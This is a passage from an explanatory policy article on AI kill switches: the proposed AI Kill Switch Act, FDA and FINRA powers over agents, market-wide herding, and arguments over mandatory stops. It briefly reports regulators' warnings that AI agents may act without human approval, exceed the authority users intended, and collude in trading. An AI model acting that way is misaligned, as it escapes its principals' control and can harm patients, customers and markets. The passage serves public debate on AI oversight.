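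The bill is aimed at large AI companies, so it wouldn't require a hospital to have its own stop or to use one. A shutdown order to the AI company could switch off the model behind the hospital's agent, but it couldn't cancel medication orders the agent had already entered.

### What the FDA and FINRA can require

American regulators have older powers that could apply to agents. If the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a medical device would cause serious harm or death, it can order the manufacturer to stop distributing the device and tell hospitals to stop using it. The FDA could use this power on the hospital agent only if the agent counts as a medical device.

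US law excludes some software that supports clinicians' decisions from FDA regulation, if they can review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software. An agent that changes a dose by itself does more than recommend, so it would probably not qualify. If a pharmacist has to approve every change, the supplier has a better case for exclusion. Perversely, an approval step might take the agent out of the FDA's control even if the pharmacist has only 48 seconds for each order and approves nearly everything.

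FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, warns in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority the user meant to give them, and work through so many steps that people can't easily trace what happened. It suggests that firms consider where a person should oversee the agent, how to record its actions and how to restrict what it can do. These suggestions create no new legal duties, but an existing SEC rule requires brokers to apply pre-trade limits, including to orders an agent sends to the market.

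### Stopping a whole market

A firm's own kill switch may be of little use if every agent works as designed but their combined trading causes a crash. Breeden, who proposed considering a market-wide stop, said agents could make markets more volatile if they responded in similar ways to the same events. The Bank of England is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of agents make them herd, Computer Weekly reports.

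A simple model shows why herding matters. Suppose each 1% fall in prices makes agents sell enough to cause a further fall of f%. The total fall is then

initial fall / (1 − f)

If f is 0.5, an initial fall of 1% becomes 2%. If the agents react so similarly that f is 0.9, the same initial fall becomes 10%. Each firm may see nothing wrong with its own agent, because the agent is only selling into a falling market. A market-wide pause would break the cycle, but it would also block investors who need to sell for unrelated reasons, such as to meet a payment due that day.

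Stock exchanges already have circuit breakers that pause trading after a sharp price movement. These work even if nobody knows who caused the movement. A switch that stopped only AI agents would disrupt less trading, but the authorities would need to know which orders came from agents, and firms might disagree about what counts as an agent.

The Bank's concern has grown during 2026. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch in September (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). In November Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents might also collude and threaten liquidity, the ability to buy and sell easily (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The committee's assessment that month covered payments and investment services as well as trading (Business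 Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*). The Bank's simulations may help it decide whether a market-wide stop is necessary, although simulated agents could herd more or less than the ones firms eventually use.

### Should the law require a stop?

Lieu argues that a stop should be mandatory because AI has moved from answering questions to taking actions, so companies need a way to prevent catastrophic harm and the government needs clear authority to step in. Perez's incidents offer some support, since harmful systems usually kept running. Without a mandate, competition may also push companies to do too little, because a company that delays its product to build and test a stop bears the whole cost, while patients or customers get much of the benefit.

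One objection is that a stop can cause more harm than the fault. If 500 hospitals used agents built on the same model and one agent started cancelling orders wrongly, shutting down the model would also stop the 499 agents that were working properly. The AI Kill Switch Act allows for an order to suspend a single account, which would avoid most of this disruption. The measures the government could require under the Act also include moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service while their AI is unavailable.

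Critics can also object that no single company controls an agent. Perez identifies six places where someone might interrupt it: the model, the connections to its tools, the server running its program, the servers running the model, the processors and the electricity supply. A different company may control each one, so several may have to act to stop the agent completely. EU law mostly requires these companies to notify one another and doesn't require anyone to confirm that the agent has stopped.

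Voluntary cooperation has worked before, but it is fragile. After the Conficker computer worm began spreading in 2008, security companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it. A participant later said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Perez would require every company that controls one of these places to maintain a stop, use it when ordered and agree on a plan with the others before deployment. In principle, this solves the problem of companies refusing to take part, but nobody has yet tried it with agents, and companies in other countries might ignore the order.

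The most serious objection to letting governments order a stop is that they may misuse the power. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who predicts that officials are "far more likely" to misuse the bill than to stop an emergency with it. He gives no figures, but governments have issued disputed stop orders before. The US government suspended deepwater drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. When a court blocked the suspension, the government withdrew it and issued a similar one. Perez cites an estimate that about 60,000 jobs were lost.

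The AI Kill Switch Act offers some protection against misuse. A company could ask the government to reconsider an order within 48 hours, receive a decision within five days and then go to a federal appeals court. It would have to obey in the meantime or risk a fine of $20 million a day. Requiring this is reasonable in a real emergency, when waiting for a court could defeat the order's purpose, but it makes a mistaken order expensive. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for lifting it. Perez recommends that every order include its reasons and the conditions for ending it, and that it expire after a short period unless officials show that it is still necessary.

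Thierer's fear of misuse is a reason to limit who may order a stop, but not a reason to let companies operate without one. A law could require a hospital's supplier to build and test a stop without letting any official use it. Thierer also objects that, under such a requirement, companies would do the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. That could happen if the law required only a button. It would be less of a problem if companies had to prove in regular drills that the stop worked within a set time, because a company that did only the minimum would still have a working stop.
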